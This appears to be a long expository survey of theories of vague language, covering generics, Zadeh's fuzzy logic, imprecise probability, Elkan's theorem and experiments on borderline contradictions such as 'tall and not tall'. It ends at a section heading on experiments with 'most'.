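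Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, treat generics as Lassiter and Goodman treat "tall". A generic is true if the share of the kind that has the property (its prevalence) is above a threshold, which the listener doesn't know. A person who is asked whether a generic is true behaves like a speaker deciding whether saying it would bring a listener's beliefs closer to the facts than staying silent would.

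If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the model reduces to a short formula. Let *p* be the prevalence in the kind and *m* the average prevalence across comparable kinds. The probability that someone endorses the generic is then

*p*^λ / (*p*^λ + *m*^λ),

where λ measures choosiness, like α above. Tessler and Goodman's estimate of λ was 2.47. The averages in the table are invented for illustration.

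| Generic | *p* | *m* | Probability of endorsement | Fuzzy degree with "most" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Robins lay eggs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Robins are female | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Kangaroos have spots | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0 |

"Robins are female" gets only 0.5 because it tells the listener nothing that she wouldn't expect of any animal.

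Tessler and Goodman asked 100 people whether they agreed with 30 generics about animals. Another 57 people estimated what percentage of various animals had each property. Prevalence alone explained 51 percent of the variation in agreement. Adding cue validity, which is how strongly the property points to that kind of animal, raised this to 73 percent. A model with the best single threshold, 34 percent, explained 93 percent of the variation, but it treated about a fifth of the answers as random guesses. It also predicted equal agreement with "tigers eat people" and "peacocks have beautiful feathers", although 69 percent of people agreed with the first and 99 percent with the second. The model with an uncertain threshold explained 99.8 percent of the variation.

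That last figure measures how well the model fits the data rather than how well it predicts new data, because Tessler and Goodman also used the 30 levels of agreement in setting the model's parameters. They did check that the fitting had not distorted the prevalence estimates.

They also studied sentences about habits, which are close to Zadeh's example of when Robert gets home. Here they could set the frequencies themselves, for instance by telling 150 people that Bill had smoked three times in the past month. Frequency alone explained only about a third of the variation in whether people agreed with "Bill smokes cigarettes" and similar sentences. People accepted "climbs mountains" for someone who had done it three times in a year, but not "runs", presumably because most people who run do it far more often than that.

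In this theory, prevalence is what a person expects of the next case, not a count of past cases. "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" can therefore be true even if no such mail has ever arrived. This definition handles some awkward examples, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless someone measures the expectations separately.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments support the idea that people compare kinds, but one result is hard for the formula to explain. Rothermund and Deutsch (2025), in *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, introduced people to two invented kinds of creature, one after the other. Some traits belonged to a quarter, a half or three quarters of one kind and to none of the other, while other traits were equally common in both. In three experiments, people accepted generics more readily if the trait was distinctive, but only for the kind they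 had met second. The formula doesn't include the order of learning, so a defender of it would have to argue that order changes people's memory of how common a trait is.

Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, gave people exact figures for two groups of aliens and independently varied how common a feature was in one group, how much more common it was there than in the other, and whether it was dangerous. According to a summary by Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, people's acceptance of a generic depended on how common the feature was in one group compared with the other, as the formula implies. Danger also seemed to make a generic more acceptable, but only at intermediate prevalence, and the formula has no term for danger. Tessler and Goodman suggest that danger has this effect by changing people's beliefs about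 how common a feature is, which is less plausible when people have been given exact figures.

Another difficulty is that people reject some generics even when the property is both common and distinctive. Abassy and colleagues cite "humans are over three years old", which is true of nearly all humans and presumably of a much smaller share of most other animals. With the figures used above for "birds fly", the formula would give it 0.96. Some psychologists explain the rejection by saying that a generic must state something characteristic of the kind. Abassy and colleagues also report that prevalence and cue validity together explain only 55 percent of the variation in people's ratings of 64 generics from an earlier study.

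*Why boys cry and don't cry* proposes that people can also take a generic as a norm, which they then endorse or reject, rather than as a description. Someone who disagrees with "boys don't cry" may be objecting to a rule rather than estimating how many boys cry.

### Whether there is a cut-off to be uncertain about

If "tall" has no real cut-off, it is unclear what the hearer is uncertain about. Epistemicists believe there is a real but unknown cut-off. In Lassiter and Goodman's model, the hearer imagines a speaker who knows the cut-off when he chooses his words. But people who have just called someone tall probably don't have an exact cut-off, and few could name one to the centimetre.

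Tessler and Goodman avoid part of this difficulty. The speaker in their model never consults a cut-off. They call the cut-off a "nuisance parameter" and average over its possible values, which leaves a curve. This curve differs from a fuzzy membership function when several people are involved, because one cut-off has to apply to all of them, and this is why the theories disagree about the two countries. The cut-off could therefore help predict what people say about groups, even if nobody has one in mind.

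The dependence on priors is harder to deal with. For animals, Tessler and Goodman could measure what people believed beforehand, which is better than inventing a curve. Zadeh's problem provides only a sentence, and listeners with different priors can draw very different conclusions from it. Suppose one listener initially thinks the average height is between 160 and 180 cm, and another thinks it is between 150 and 200 cm. Their estimates start 5 cm apart, but are almost 12 cm apart after they hear that most Swedes are tall.

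## Bounds instead of single numbers: possibility theory and imprecise probability

The two listeners in the last example started from different priors and estimated the average Swede's height at 175 and 186.8 cm. Someone with no reason to prefer either prior could report that range. Theories of imprecise probability generalize this idea by representing a state of belief as a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. The lower probability of an event is the lowest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest.

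Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, explains the bounds in terms of bets. For a ticket that pays one dollar if an event happens, the lower probability is the most a person would pay for it, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. Bayesians assume the two prices are the same, which Walley calls the "Bayesian dogma of precision". But if a person knows only that an urn contains coloured balls, it is hard to name one fair price for a bet that the first ball drawn is red.

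Spreading probability evenly doesn't solve this. Didier Dubois argues that someone who knows nothing should be equally confident in every event that is neither certain nor impossible. With three outcomes there are six such events, but an even spread gives each single outcome 1/3 and each pair 2/3. Giving all six a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 treats them alike.

Walley agreed with Zadeh that a single probability distribution is often more precise than the evidence justifies. But he saw Zadeh's possibility measures as a special case of a wider theory of probability, not as an alternative to it.

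### Possibility as an upper probability

Zadeh's possibilities, such as the degree to which each age counts as "young", were only loosely linked to probability. To measure how well the two agree, Zadeh multiplied the possibility of each outcome by its probability and added the results. Suppose Hans eats two eggs on half of all mornings and eight on the other half. Two eggs have possibility 1 and eight have possibility 0.2, so the agreement is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6.

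Dubois and Prade made the link strict by treating possibility as an upper probability. A possibility distribution then represents the set of all probability distributions in which no event is more probable than it is possible. The probability distribution for how many eggs Hans eats is not in this set, because eight eggs have probability 0.5 and possibility only 0.2. The lower probability of an event is 1 minus the possibility that it doesn't happen.

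Walley shows how such numbers could arise from "Mary is young". The sentence is no evidence against any low age, but it is some evidence that Mary is under 30 and strong evidence that she is under 40. Walley suggests a lower probability for "Mary is at most *w* years old" that rises in a straight line from 0 at 15 to 1 at 40. At 30 it is 0.6, so someone who accepts this would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Mary is 30 or younger. The upper probability that she is older than 30 is 0.4. All of that 0.4 could belong to a single age just above 30, so the upper probability of a range of ages equals the highest possibility in the range, as in Zadeh's rule. (These figures also need a comparison class, since Mary might be young to be walking or young to be retiring.)

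In *A behavioral model for linguistic uncertainty*, Walley and de Cooman (2001) applied this approach to "monotonic" predicates. "Tall" is monotonic because anyone taller than a tall person is also tall. Lawry, González-Rodríguez and Tang (2009) report in *Imprecise Probabilities from Imprecise Descriptions of Real Numbers* that Walley and de Cooman argued that such words naturally give rise to possibility distributions.

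In 1985, Zadeh challenged probabilists to represent "it is very likely that Mary is young". Walley's method multiplies the 0.6 by the lowest probability that "likely" or "very likely" allows. If "likely" means a probability of at least 0.5, then "it is likely that Mary is young" lowers the 0.6 to 0.3. If "very likely" means at least 0.8, the result is 0.48. Zadeh's method instead grades every possible probability distribution for Mary's age. Walley finds this strange because it implies that a speaker who says "likely" has an exact probability in mind and describes it vaguely. He also rejects Cheeseman's use of 0.9 for "probably", since a listener who had heard only that word would then have to bet at odds of nine to one.

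Grading probability distributions can also produce precision that the premises don't contain. Suppose a football team's probability of winning is at most one half, and it is at least as likely to win as to draw and at least as likely to draw as to lose. Its probability of losing could then be anything from 0 to 1/3. When Walley translates the three judgements into fuzzy constraints and combines them with the min rule, the bounds narrow to 0.11 and 0.28 because of the shape of the curves.

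But possibility measures are too limited to replace probability. If a coin is fair, heads and tails each have an upper probability of 0.5, and the max rule would also give "heads or tails" 0.5, even though one of them is certain to happen. Walley therefore thinks possibility measures suit only some problems. De Cooman, Vejnarová and Zaffalon (2007) report a widespread belief among researchers that none of the several rival theories of bounds is consistently better than the rest, in *Proceedings of the Fifth International Symposium on Imprecise Probability*.

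### Grades as votes

A membership grade can also be the share of experts who would apply a word. In *How to Fully Represent Expert Information about Imprecise Properties in a Computer*, Nguyen and Kreinovich imagine experts who each have a sharp cut-off for "tall". If four experts set it at 170, 180, 180 and 200 cm, three of them would call a 182 cm person tall, so that height has a grade of 3/4. Each expert uses the word in a two-valued way, and the grade measures only their disagreement.

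Mathematicians call this a random set, a collection of ordinary sets that each have a probability. Here "180 cm and over" has probability 1/2, and "170 cm and over" and "200 cm and over" have 1/4 each. The grades contain less information than the votes. Suppose a tenth of experts think a 50-year-old is old, and eight tenths think a 60-year-old is. Under the min rule, "50 is old and 60 is not" is true to degree 0.1, the smaller of 0.1 and 1 − 0.8. But no expert who uses a cut-off age would accept that sentence. Nguyen and Kreinovich therefore call a fuzzy set a first approximation to a random set. They add that some grades don't come from votes, for instance when a single expert marks 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

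Most speakers have no sharp cut-off to vote with. Jonathan Lawry's label semantics deals with this by focusing on which words are *appropriate* to use. For example, a witness to a robbery has to decide whether saying "tall" will help the police find the robber, and knowing that the description is partly true doesn't settle whether to use it. Lawry and colleagues suggest that people make such decisions as if shared conventions fixed where each word applies, even though no authority set these conventions and they may not exist in any formal sense. They call this assumption the "epistemic stance". It keeps the useful part of epistemicism, the idea that speakers are uncertain about a boundary, without requiring the boundary to be objectively correct.

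In the formal version, each word has prototypes and applies to anything within an uncertain distance of them. Suppose the prototypes of "tall" are all heights from 185 cm up, and the distance is equally likely to be anything up to 20 cm. The cut-off for "tall" is then equally likely to be anywhere from 165 to 185 cm, which produces the standard curve. If the police hear that the robber is tall, they can conclude that the probability that he is 175 cm or shorter is between 0 and 0.5.

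If the police also have a prior, they get a spread of probabilities. Suppose that 175, 180 and 185 cm were equally likely beforehand. The probability that the robber is 185 cm is now 1/3, 1/2 or 1, depending on which of these heights the cut-off excludes. Lawry and colleagues keep the spread, whereas a Bayesian would average over the cut-offs, as in Laskey's example about her son, and get 0.44.

Giulianella Coletti and Romano Scozzafava stay closer to ordinary probability. They define the grade of 175 cm in "tall" as the probability that you would *claim* a person is tall, given that they are 175 cm. The claim is a yes-or-no event, so the definition keeps bivalence. Since each height is a separate condition, any curve between 0 and 1 is consistent with the axioms. Not claiming that someone is tall also differs from claiming that they are not tall, so in borderline cases you might claim neither.

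### Bounds on the average Swede

If heights range from 150 to 200 cm and "tall" follows the standard curve, Zadeh's graded answer to the Swedes problem is a set of intervals for the average height, one for each reading of "most". For example, the average heights with a possibility of at least 0.5 start at 172.75 cm, which is the lower limit if "most" means at least 0.65.

The four experts give another kind of graded answer. If "most" means more than half, the calculation used for the two-valued theories gives lower limits on average height of 160, 165 and 175 cm for cut-offs of 170, 180 and 200 cm, respectively.

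| Interpretation | Conclusion about the average height |
|---|---|
| Set of distributions, "most" at least 0.5 | 167.5 to 200 cm |
| Set of distributions, "most" at least 0.8 | 178 to 200 cm |
| Zadeh's graded range | Possibility rises from 0 at 167.5 cm to 1 at 178 cm |
| The same range as an upper probability | Expected value between 172.75 and 200 cm |
| One of the four experts, each equally likely to be the speaker | Above 160 cm; above 165 cm with lower probability 3/4 |
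| Maximum entropy, "most" equal to 0.75 | 183.1 cm |

The maximum-entropy figure is compatible with every other row, so these theories don't contradict one another, but they differ in how much they assume beyond the sentence itself.

### A bet on a box of mostly black balls

A range is harder to use when someone has to act on it. If the earlier bet on a box of mostly black balls had stakes ten times as high, a black ball would win 10 dollars and a white one would lose 20. For a proportion *p* of black balls, the expected gain would be 30*p* − 20 dollars.

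| Proportion of black balls | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 |
| 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +4 |
| 1 | +10 |

"Most" fits proportions on both sides of 2/3, so the sentence doesn't settle whether the bet is a good one.

Zadeh would leave the expected gain as a fuzzy set, as he proposed in the 2002 note. Its possibility curve is the same as for the smaller bet, with every amount multiplied by ten. Zadeh resisted reducing such an answer to one number. When Konrad did this for a similar choice, Zadeh replied that using expected values "trivializes what is intrinsically a complex decision problem". He may be right, but the player still has to accept or decline the bet. The curve's centre of gravity is a gain of about 4.43 dollars, which favours accepting, though using the centre of gravity to decide is only a convention.

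An imprecise-probability theorist would compare the bounds on the expected gain, which are −5 and +10 dollars. She has no clear reason to accept the bet, which could lose her 5 dollars on average, or to take the other side, which could lose her 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes being undecided in this way from being indifferent. If we add one dollar to every outcome, an indifferent person will accept the bet, but the theorist's range only moves to between −4 and +11, so she is still undecided. Treating Zadeh's curve as an upper probability narrows the original range to between −0.50 and +10, which still includes a possible loss. To choose, she needs a further rule, such as picking the option with the better worst case, which would lead her to decline.

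Many people seem to choose cautiously when probabilities are unclear. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that red is more probable than blue, and the second suggests the reverse, so no single distribution explains both. The worst-case rule explains both, because blue and yellow could each have a probability as low as 0. Konrad considered such choices mistakes, and thought we should reject any prescriptive theory that reproduces human decisions in every respect. The encyclopedia also reports another explanation, that people suspect the odds are rigged.

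A Bayesian would put a distribution on *p* and accept if its average is above 2/3. Jason recommended this kind of averaging. If the Bayesian considers every proportion from 0.5 to 1 equally likely, the average is 0.75 and the expected gain is 2.50 dollars, so he accepts. But he might reason that a speaker would have said "almost all" if more than 80 percent of the balls were black. With every proportion from 0.5 to 0.8 equally likely, the average is 0.65 and the expected loss is 50 cents, so he declines. He gets a definite answer either way, but the expected gain of 2.50 dollars doesn't show how easily a different reading of "most" would reverse it.

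The bounds are enough to judge some bets. If drawing a white ball cost only 10 dollars, the expected gain would be between 0 and 10 dollars, so nobody who trusted the sentence would expect to lose money on average.

### Whether the bounds become too wide

Zadeh admired Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, but in 2005 he described computing with them as "far from definitive solution". The bounds can be correct but useless. For example, Zadeh complained that all we can say about the probability that Robert has a PhD is that it lies between 0 and 1.

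Bounds also tend to widen as a calculation goes on. Zadeh's test problem was to find the totals for one variable from a table of joint probabilities, each known only approximately. Suppose the table has ten rows and ten columns, and each entry is between 0.005 and 0.015. A row total can then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. Finding this range takes only addition, although Zadeh thought that even the interval version of the problem was computationally nontrivial. The bigger problem is the width of the range. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the bounds allow for all ten entries in a row being too high together.

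In another problem, Zadeh asked for the probability that a positive integer is 15 if we know only that it is not small, where *n* is "small" to degree 1/*n*. If we read possibilities as upper probabilities, the answer is between 0 and 14/15. These bounds are nearly uninformative because we learn hardly anything about whether a number is 15 from knowing that it isn't small. Maximum entropy gives no answer, since probability cannot be spread evenly over infinitely many integers. This failure comes from the infinite range, not from the imprecision that Zadeh blamed for such problems. Maximum entropy would work if the integers had an upper limit of 100.

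Walley's own example of Mary is more troubling. Suppose we know that she is young and then learn that she is at least 5 years old. This should hardly matter, yet every age from 5 up to 40 becomes fully possible. For example, one distribution consistent with "Mary is young" gives her a 0.96 probability of being 3 and a 0.04 probability of being 39. Once we rule out 3, the probability that she is 39 rises to 1 under that distribution.

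Walley discusses two remedies. The first is to add a judgement that the original model left out. If we had also said that Mary is at least 5 with probability 0.9 or more, the upper probability that she is over 30 would rise only from 0.4 to about 0.44. The second is to use the statistician Arthur Dempster's updating rule instead, which leaves the upper probability at 0.4. Walley calls Dempster's rule "arguably more reasonable" in this case. The first remedy seems better founded because it removes the absurd distributions themselves, but it requires someone to notice them.

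Further evidence can also narrow the bounds. In *Computation with Imprecise Probabilities*, a message to the same mailing list, Zadeh asked how old Vera is if she has a son in his mid-twenties and a daughter in her mid-thirties, and mothers are usually between about 20 and 40 when a child is born. If the children are 25 and 35, the son's age puts Vera between 45 and 65, and the daughter's puts her between 55 and 75. If "usually" means at least 90 percent of the time, both ranges hold with probability at least 0.8, whether or not the births are independent. The lower probability that Vera is between 55 and 65 is therefore 0.8.

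## Is partial truth a kind of probability?

Walley, Lawry and the Bayesians disagree about a good deal, but they all interpret the grade of "tall" in terms of probability. Zadeh thought this missed the main point. Suppose we have measured a man at 175 cm. He is tall to degree 0.5 on the standard curve, even though no uncertainty seems to remain.

### A man whose height is known

Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets use the same height in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994), a debate in the magazine IEEE Expert. Like Zadeh in his example of the two honest Roberts, they separate partial truth from uncertainty, a distinction they credit to Bruno de Finetti, who helped found the view that probabilities are degrees of belief.

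Bayesians reply that we still don't know whether a speaker would call the man tall. In *Fuzzy sets vs. Bayesian Network, control* (2000), from the mailing-list exchange that included Laskey, one contributor replaces the speaker with an oracle. The computer scientist Charles Elkan, whose article opened the IEEE Expert debate, made a similar suggestion and doubted that the line between partial truth and uncertainty is well defined.

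We can test the reply by removing the remaining uncertainty. Suppose we ask all 100 speakers in a village whether the man is tall, and 50 say yes. The probability that any particular villager says yes is now 0 or 1. But the man is no more clearly tall than before, and someone who has read all 100 answers may still want to say "sort of". The share of speakers who say yes is still 0.5, which is a fact about how the village uses the word. Gaines (1978), in *Fuzzy and Probability Uncertainty Logics*, shows that yes-or-no answers from a population can serve as an interpretation of either fuzzy logic or probability, so this share doesn't settle which rules the grades should follow.

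The Bayesian's probability is therefore about the speaker rather than the man. This is often harmless. Police who hear that a robber was tall, for example, need to know which heights witnesses call tall. But suppose a theatre needs a tall actor and can either hire the man of 175 cm or toss a coin between actors of 165 and 185 cm. The probability that a speaker would call the new actor tall is 0.5 either way, but the first choice guarantees an actor of middling height and the second is a gamble. A Bayesian can represent this difference by assigning each height a value to the theatre, but that value measures how well the height suits the part, which is closer to a grade than to a probability.

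### Anna and Bo

Even if grades don't measure uncertainty, they might still combine like probabilities. If Anna is 175 cm and Bo is 173 cm, they are tall to degrees 0.5 and 0.4. The last column of the table assumes a single cut-off for "tall", equally likely to be anywhere from 165 to 185 cm.

| Sentence | Min and max rules | Probability with one cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is tall and not tall | 0.5 | 0 |
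| Anna is tall or not tall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Anna and Bo are both tall | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Anna is tall and Bo is not | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Bo is tall and Anna is not | 0.4 | 0 |

The two columns agree in the third row because any cut-off that makes Bo tall also makes Anna tall. As Gaines shows, the min rule gives the correct probability that two events both occur exactly when one of them implies the other. Multiplying is correct when they are independent. The min rule is wrong in the last row because "Bo is tall" and "Anna is not tall" cannot both be true.

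The sentence in that row is like Nguyen and Kreinovich's "50 is old and 60 is not", which no consistent speaker would accept. But the min rule makes the row's sentence as true as "Anna and Bo are both tall".

Another truth-functional formula for "and" would not help. Suppose Carl is also 175 cm. "Carl is tall" and "Carl is not tall" are then both true to degree 0.5, so any truth-functional rule must give "Anna is tall and Carl is tall" the same degree as "Anna is tall and Carl is not". The min rule gives both 0.5, and multiplying gives both 0.25. But the first sentence seems about as true as "Anna is tall", and the second seems false because Anna and Carl are the same height.

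Fine's objection of 1975 has the same form. His example is a blob whose colour is on the border between red and pink. "The blob is red and the blob is pink" is false, because the two words exclude each other, but "the blob is red and the blob is red" is as borderline as "the blob is red". The simple sentences in both conjunctions are equally borderline, so their status cannot determine the status of the whole. Fine called such links between borderline sentences penumbral connections. Ripley points out in *Contradictions at the borders* (2011) that Fine also rejected, in a single sentence, "tall and not tall" for borderline cases.

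Fuzzy logicians can answer by interpreting "and" differently. Fermüller describes a model from the 1970s by Robin Giles, in which a yes-or-no test settles each simple claim but may give a different result when repeated. In Giles's game, someone who asserts "A and B" must defend whichever part an opponent picks, and pays a dollar if the test goes against it. If the speaker says "Bo is tall and Anna is not", the opponent will pick the claim about Bo, which fails with probability 0.6. The expected loss is 60 cents, and subtracting 0.6 from 1 gives 0.4, the same value as the min rule. The min rule can therefore be derived from probabilities, but the game tests only one of the two claims, whereas in ordinary speech we would expect both to hold together.

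### Degrees of truth that obey the rules of probability

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington accepted examples like Fine's but still defended degrees of truth. In the 1990s, she proposed that these degrees, which she called verities, follow the rules of probability even though they don't measure uncertainty. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity of B given A. "Given A" here means that we have decided, for the sake of argument, to count A as true.

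If we count Bo as tall, we have to count Anna as tall too. The verity of "Anna is not tall" then drops from 0.5 to 0, so the verity of "Bo is tall and Anna is not" is 0.4 × 0, or 0. If we count Anna as tall, we have to count Carl as tall, so the verity of "Anna is tall and Carl is tall" is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5.

Edgington also had an argument against the min rule that doesn't use negation. Suppose one ball is clearly red and half-way to being small, and another is half-way to being red and half-way to being small. The first is surely a better example of "red and small", but the min rule gives both 0.5. If colour and size are independent, Edgington's rule gives the first ball 0.5 and the second 0.25.

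Zadeh held that partial truth is not uncertainty and that its degrees combine by different rules from probabilities. Edgington's theory shows that we can accept the first claim and reject the second. One drawback is that, as in supervaluationism, "Anna is tall or not tall" is fully true even when neither half is. Another is that, as with ordinary probability, working out the degree of a compound sentence requires knowing how its parts are connected as well as their degrees.

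### Elkan's theorem

In 1993, Elkan published a theorem that seemed to show that fuzzy logic allows only two truth values. IEEE Expert printed a revised version the next year with fifteen replies, including one from Zadeh. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. "A and B" has the smaller of the two degrees.
2. "A or B" has the larger of the two.
3. "Not A" has 1 minus the degree of A.
4. Logically equivalent sentences have the same degree.

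In classical logic, "not (A and not B)" is equivalent to "B, or neither A nor B", since both amount to "if A then B". Suppose A is true to degree 0.2 and B to degree 0.4. The first sentence then has degree 1 − min(0.2, 0.6), or 0.8. "Neither A nor B" has degree min(0.8, 0.6), or 0.6. The degree of the second sentence is the larger of this and B's 0.4, which is 0.6. If the two sentences count as equivalent, the fourth assumption rules out degrees of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B.

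We can swap A and B or replace them with their negations to get a similar clash whenever one sentence's degree is closer to an end of the scale than the other's. So B must have either the same degree as A or 1 minus that degree. Since some people are tall to degree 1, every degree must be 0 or 1.

Most replies that discussed the theorem rejected its use of classical equivalence. Enrique Ruspini noted that the second sentence can be expanded to "(B or not A) and (B or not B)", so Elkan had in effect assumed that "B or not B" is always fully true. That assumption alone limits *b* to 0 or 1, because the truth value of "B or not B" is the larger of *b* and 1 − *b*. Dubois, Prade and Smets argued that the man of 175 cm shows why the assumption fails for gradual properties. George Klir and Bo Yuan called it "absurd" to add an outside requirement to a system and then blame the system for the result.

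Elkan's critics were right that the theorem doesn't reveal a contradiction in fuzzy logic. Double negation and the distributive laws, among others, still hold under the min and max rules, and there is no reason every classical law should. Elkan replied that someone simplifying a large set of rules might naturally use the disputed equivalence, perhaps by accident. This is a fair warning to engineers, because giving up "B or not B" also means giving up other laws that look quite different from it.

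The theorem also shows why the two sides can't simply merge their theories. We might want classically equivalent sentences to have equal degrees, "and", "or" and "not" to be truth-functional, and some degrees to fall between 0 and 1. We can't have all three, at least if small changes in the degrees of the parts never make the degree of the whole jump. Classical logic has no intermediate degrees, fuzzy logic gives up equal degrees for classically equivalent sentences, and probability gives up truth-functionality, as does Edgington. Gaines had already described the choice between fuzzy logic and probability in 1978, starting from a logic that is neutral between them. Adding "A or not A" as a law turns it into probability, and adding truth-functionality turns it into a standard fuzzy logic.

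### Ignorance and other test cases

Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel raised another objection in the IEEE Expert debate. In their example, John Doe was on a plane that crashed, and nobody knows whether he survived. If "John Doe is alive" is true to degree 0.5, then so is "John Doe is dead", and the min rule makes "John Doe is both dead and alive" half true.

The logician Lluís Godo answered a similar complaint on the mailing list in 2000. He said that fuzzy logic is only for statements without sharp boundaries, and that any other statement must have degree 0 or 1. "John Doe is alive" is therefore fully true or fully false, and we need another measure for our uncertainty about which it is. This seems right, but it doesn't help with Anna and Bo, because "tall" has no sharp boundary.

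One of Elkan's examples against the min rule fails. Elkan defined a watermelon as a melon that is red inside and green outside, and supposed that the evidence for "red inside" has strength 0.5 and the evidence for "green outside" 0.8. The min rule gives "watermelon" 0.5. Elkan thought the value should be higher because the two signs support each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that probability couldn't give a higher value either, since two things are never more probable together than the less probable one is alone. If the green skin makes a red inside more likely, we should raise the 0.5 before combining the numbers.

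Practical success doesn't show which rule is right either. Elkan observed that most working fuzzy systems were controllers with fewer than 100 rules, no long chains of inference, and numbers tuned until the machine worked. Abe Mamdani, a pioneer of fuzzy control, disagreed with much of the article but accepted that industrial success cannot justify the logic. B. Chandrasekaran recalled an experiment on Mycin, a medical expert system with its own scheme for combining uncertain evidence. Mycin solved the same cases just as well after researchers made its uncertainty values much coarser.

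### What people say about borderline cases

Much of this argument rests on philosophers' intuition that "tall and not tall" is false. When experimenters asked other people, many accepted it.

In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 people a picture of five men whose heights ranged from about 163 to 198 cm. For each man, people marked four descriptions as true or false, or said they couldn't tell. The man in the middle was about 180 cm.

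| Description of the 180 cm man | Share who said "true" |
|---|---|
| Tall | 46% |
| Not tall | 25% |
| Tall and not tall | 45% |
| Neither tall nor not tall | 54% |

Only 5 percent called the tallest man "tall and not tall", so most people were not just ticking "true" at random. The result counts against a single cut-off, under which nobody should accept the contradiction. It also raises a problem for the min rule, which it seems at first to support. Under that rule, "tall and not tall" is never truer than "not tall", so anyone who accepts the first should accept the second, yet far fewer people accepted "not tall". Probability has the same problem.

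Ripley showed 149 students seven pictures of a circle and a square, with the circle far from the square in the first and touching it in the last. For each picture, students rated how strongly they agreed with the sentence "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square" or one of three variants, from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). Each student rated the same sentence throughout. The average rating was low for the first and last pictures and peaked in between at 4.1, just above the scale's midpoint of 4. This is what the min rule would predict if the scale measured degrees of truth.

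The individual answers fit less well. Students disagreed about which picture was the most borderline, so averaging the ratings for each picture flattened the peaks. The average of each student's *highest* rating was 5.3, and the most common highest rating was 7. Under the min rule, a contradiction can be at most half true, so a 7 is too high. Fourteen students gave every picture a 1, as probability with a single cut-off would predict, while 76 gave ratings that rose and then fell.

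A fuzzy logician could say that the rating scale doesn't measure truth, and that someone might mark 7 for a half-true sentence. Ripley accepts that this is possible, but it would also remove the support that the average of 4.1 seemed to give fuzzy logic. The problem is clearer in Ripley's preferred theory, which uses Zadeh's min rule with only three values, 0, 0.5 and 1, but reads 0.5 as "both true and false" and allows people to assert such sentences. It therefore predicts full agreement with borderline contradictions, and has to explain why agreement wasn't higher.

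Uli Sauerland tested truth-functionality more directly in 2011. He compared borderline contradictions with ordinary conjunctions whose halves were about equally borderline, such as a claim about one person's height joined to a claim about another person's wealth. A truth-functional rule has to treat the two kinds alike, but people accepted the contradictions more readily. This counts against every truth-functional rule, including min. It doesn't favour probability with a single cut-off either, since that view predicts that people would accept the contradictions less readily.

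Later experiments, including some with colours, also found that people accept borderline contradictions. People tend to prefer "neither tall nor not tall" to "tall and not tall", as they did in Alxatib and Pelletier's study. Under the min and max rules the two descriptions always have the same degree of truth, and in probability theory both have probability 0, so neither theory explains the preference by itself.

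### Other reasons for saying "tall and not tall"

People may accept "tall and not tall" without taking it as a contradiction. Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that "tall" has a strong reading, tall on every acceptable cut-off, and a weak one, tall on at least one. In one of their examples, with cut-offs of 177, 180 and 182 cm, a man of 179 cm is neither tall nor not tall on the strong reading, but he is both on the weak reading. Hearers who find that "tall and not tall" can't be true on the strong reading can switch to the weak one. This would explain why people accept "tall and not tall" more often than "not tall" alone.

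An earlier Italian study with 652 students, which Alxatib and Pelletier discuss, suggests that people do use the strong reading for simple sentences. In its first trial, students asked for the smallest height at which it is true to call a man tall gave 178.3 cm on average. Others, asked for the greatest height at which it is false, gave 167.2 cm on average. The students may just have been cautious, as the researchers thought. Either way, the averages leave a range of about 11 cm in which people avoided both verdicts.

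Another possibility is that the standard for "near" changes mid-sentence. Ripley tested a simple version of this idea with "the circle both is and isn't near the square", which uses "near" only once. If "near" worked like "you", it could have only one meaning there, and agreement should have dropped, but it didn't. People might still judge the two halves separately and shift their standard in between.

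Such a shift could also reconcile the results with probability. The philosopher Égré derives people's acceptance of "tall and not tall" from a model in which they perceive size with random error and apply a criterion that can move. Blutner, Pothos and Bruza, in *A quantum probability perspective on borderline vagueness*, instead use the probability rules of quantum mechanics to fit the experimental findings. Both approaches use probabilities, but neither treats "tall and not tall" as an event determined by a single cut-off.

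So people's acceptance of "tall and not tall" doesn't establish the min rule. "Bo is tall and Anna is not" would be a better test, because it isn't a familiar way to describe a borderline case. If people can see that Bo is shorter than Anna, presumably almost all of them would reject the sentence, but the min rule still makes it true to degree 0.4.

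## What people mean by "most", "usually" and "tall"

In Alxatib and Pelletier's experiment, 46 percent of people said that a man about 180 cm in height was "tall". Like any classification probability, this figure could arise because people have different sharp cut-offs or because each person hesitates. So a smooth curve for the group doesn't show that any one person's use of "tall" is gradual.

We can separate the two explanations by asking the same people again. Suppose half of a group calls a man of 175 cm tall. If everyone has a fixed cut-off, they will all repeat their answers. If each person says "tall" half the time, about half of them will change their answer. A single survey can't distinguish these cases, which is why Ramotowska (2023), in *Uncovering the Structure of Semantic Representations Using a Computational Model*, fits a separate curve to each person instead of averaging first.

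Most of the careful experiments are about "most", which is easier to study than "tall" because experimenters can state a percentage exactly and don't have to choose a comparison class.

### Checking whether most of the dots are yellow

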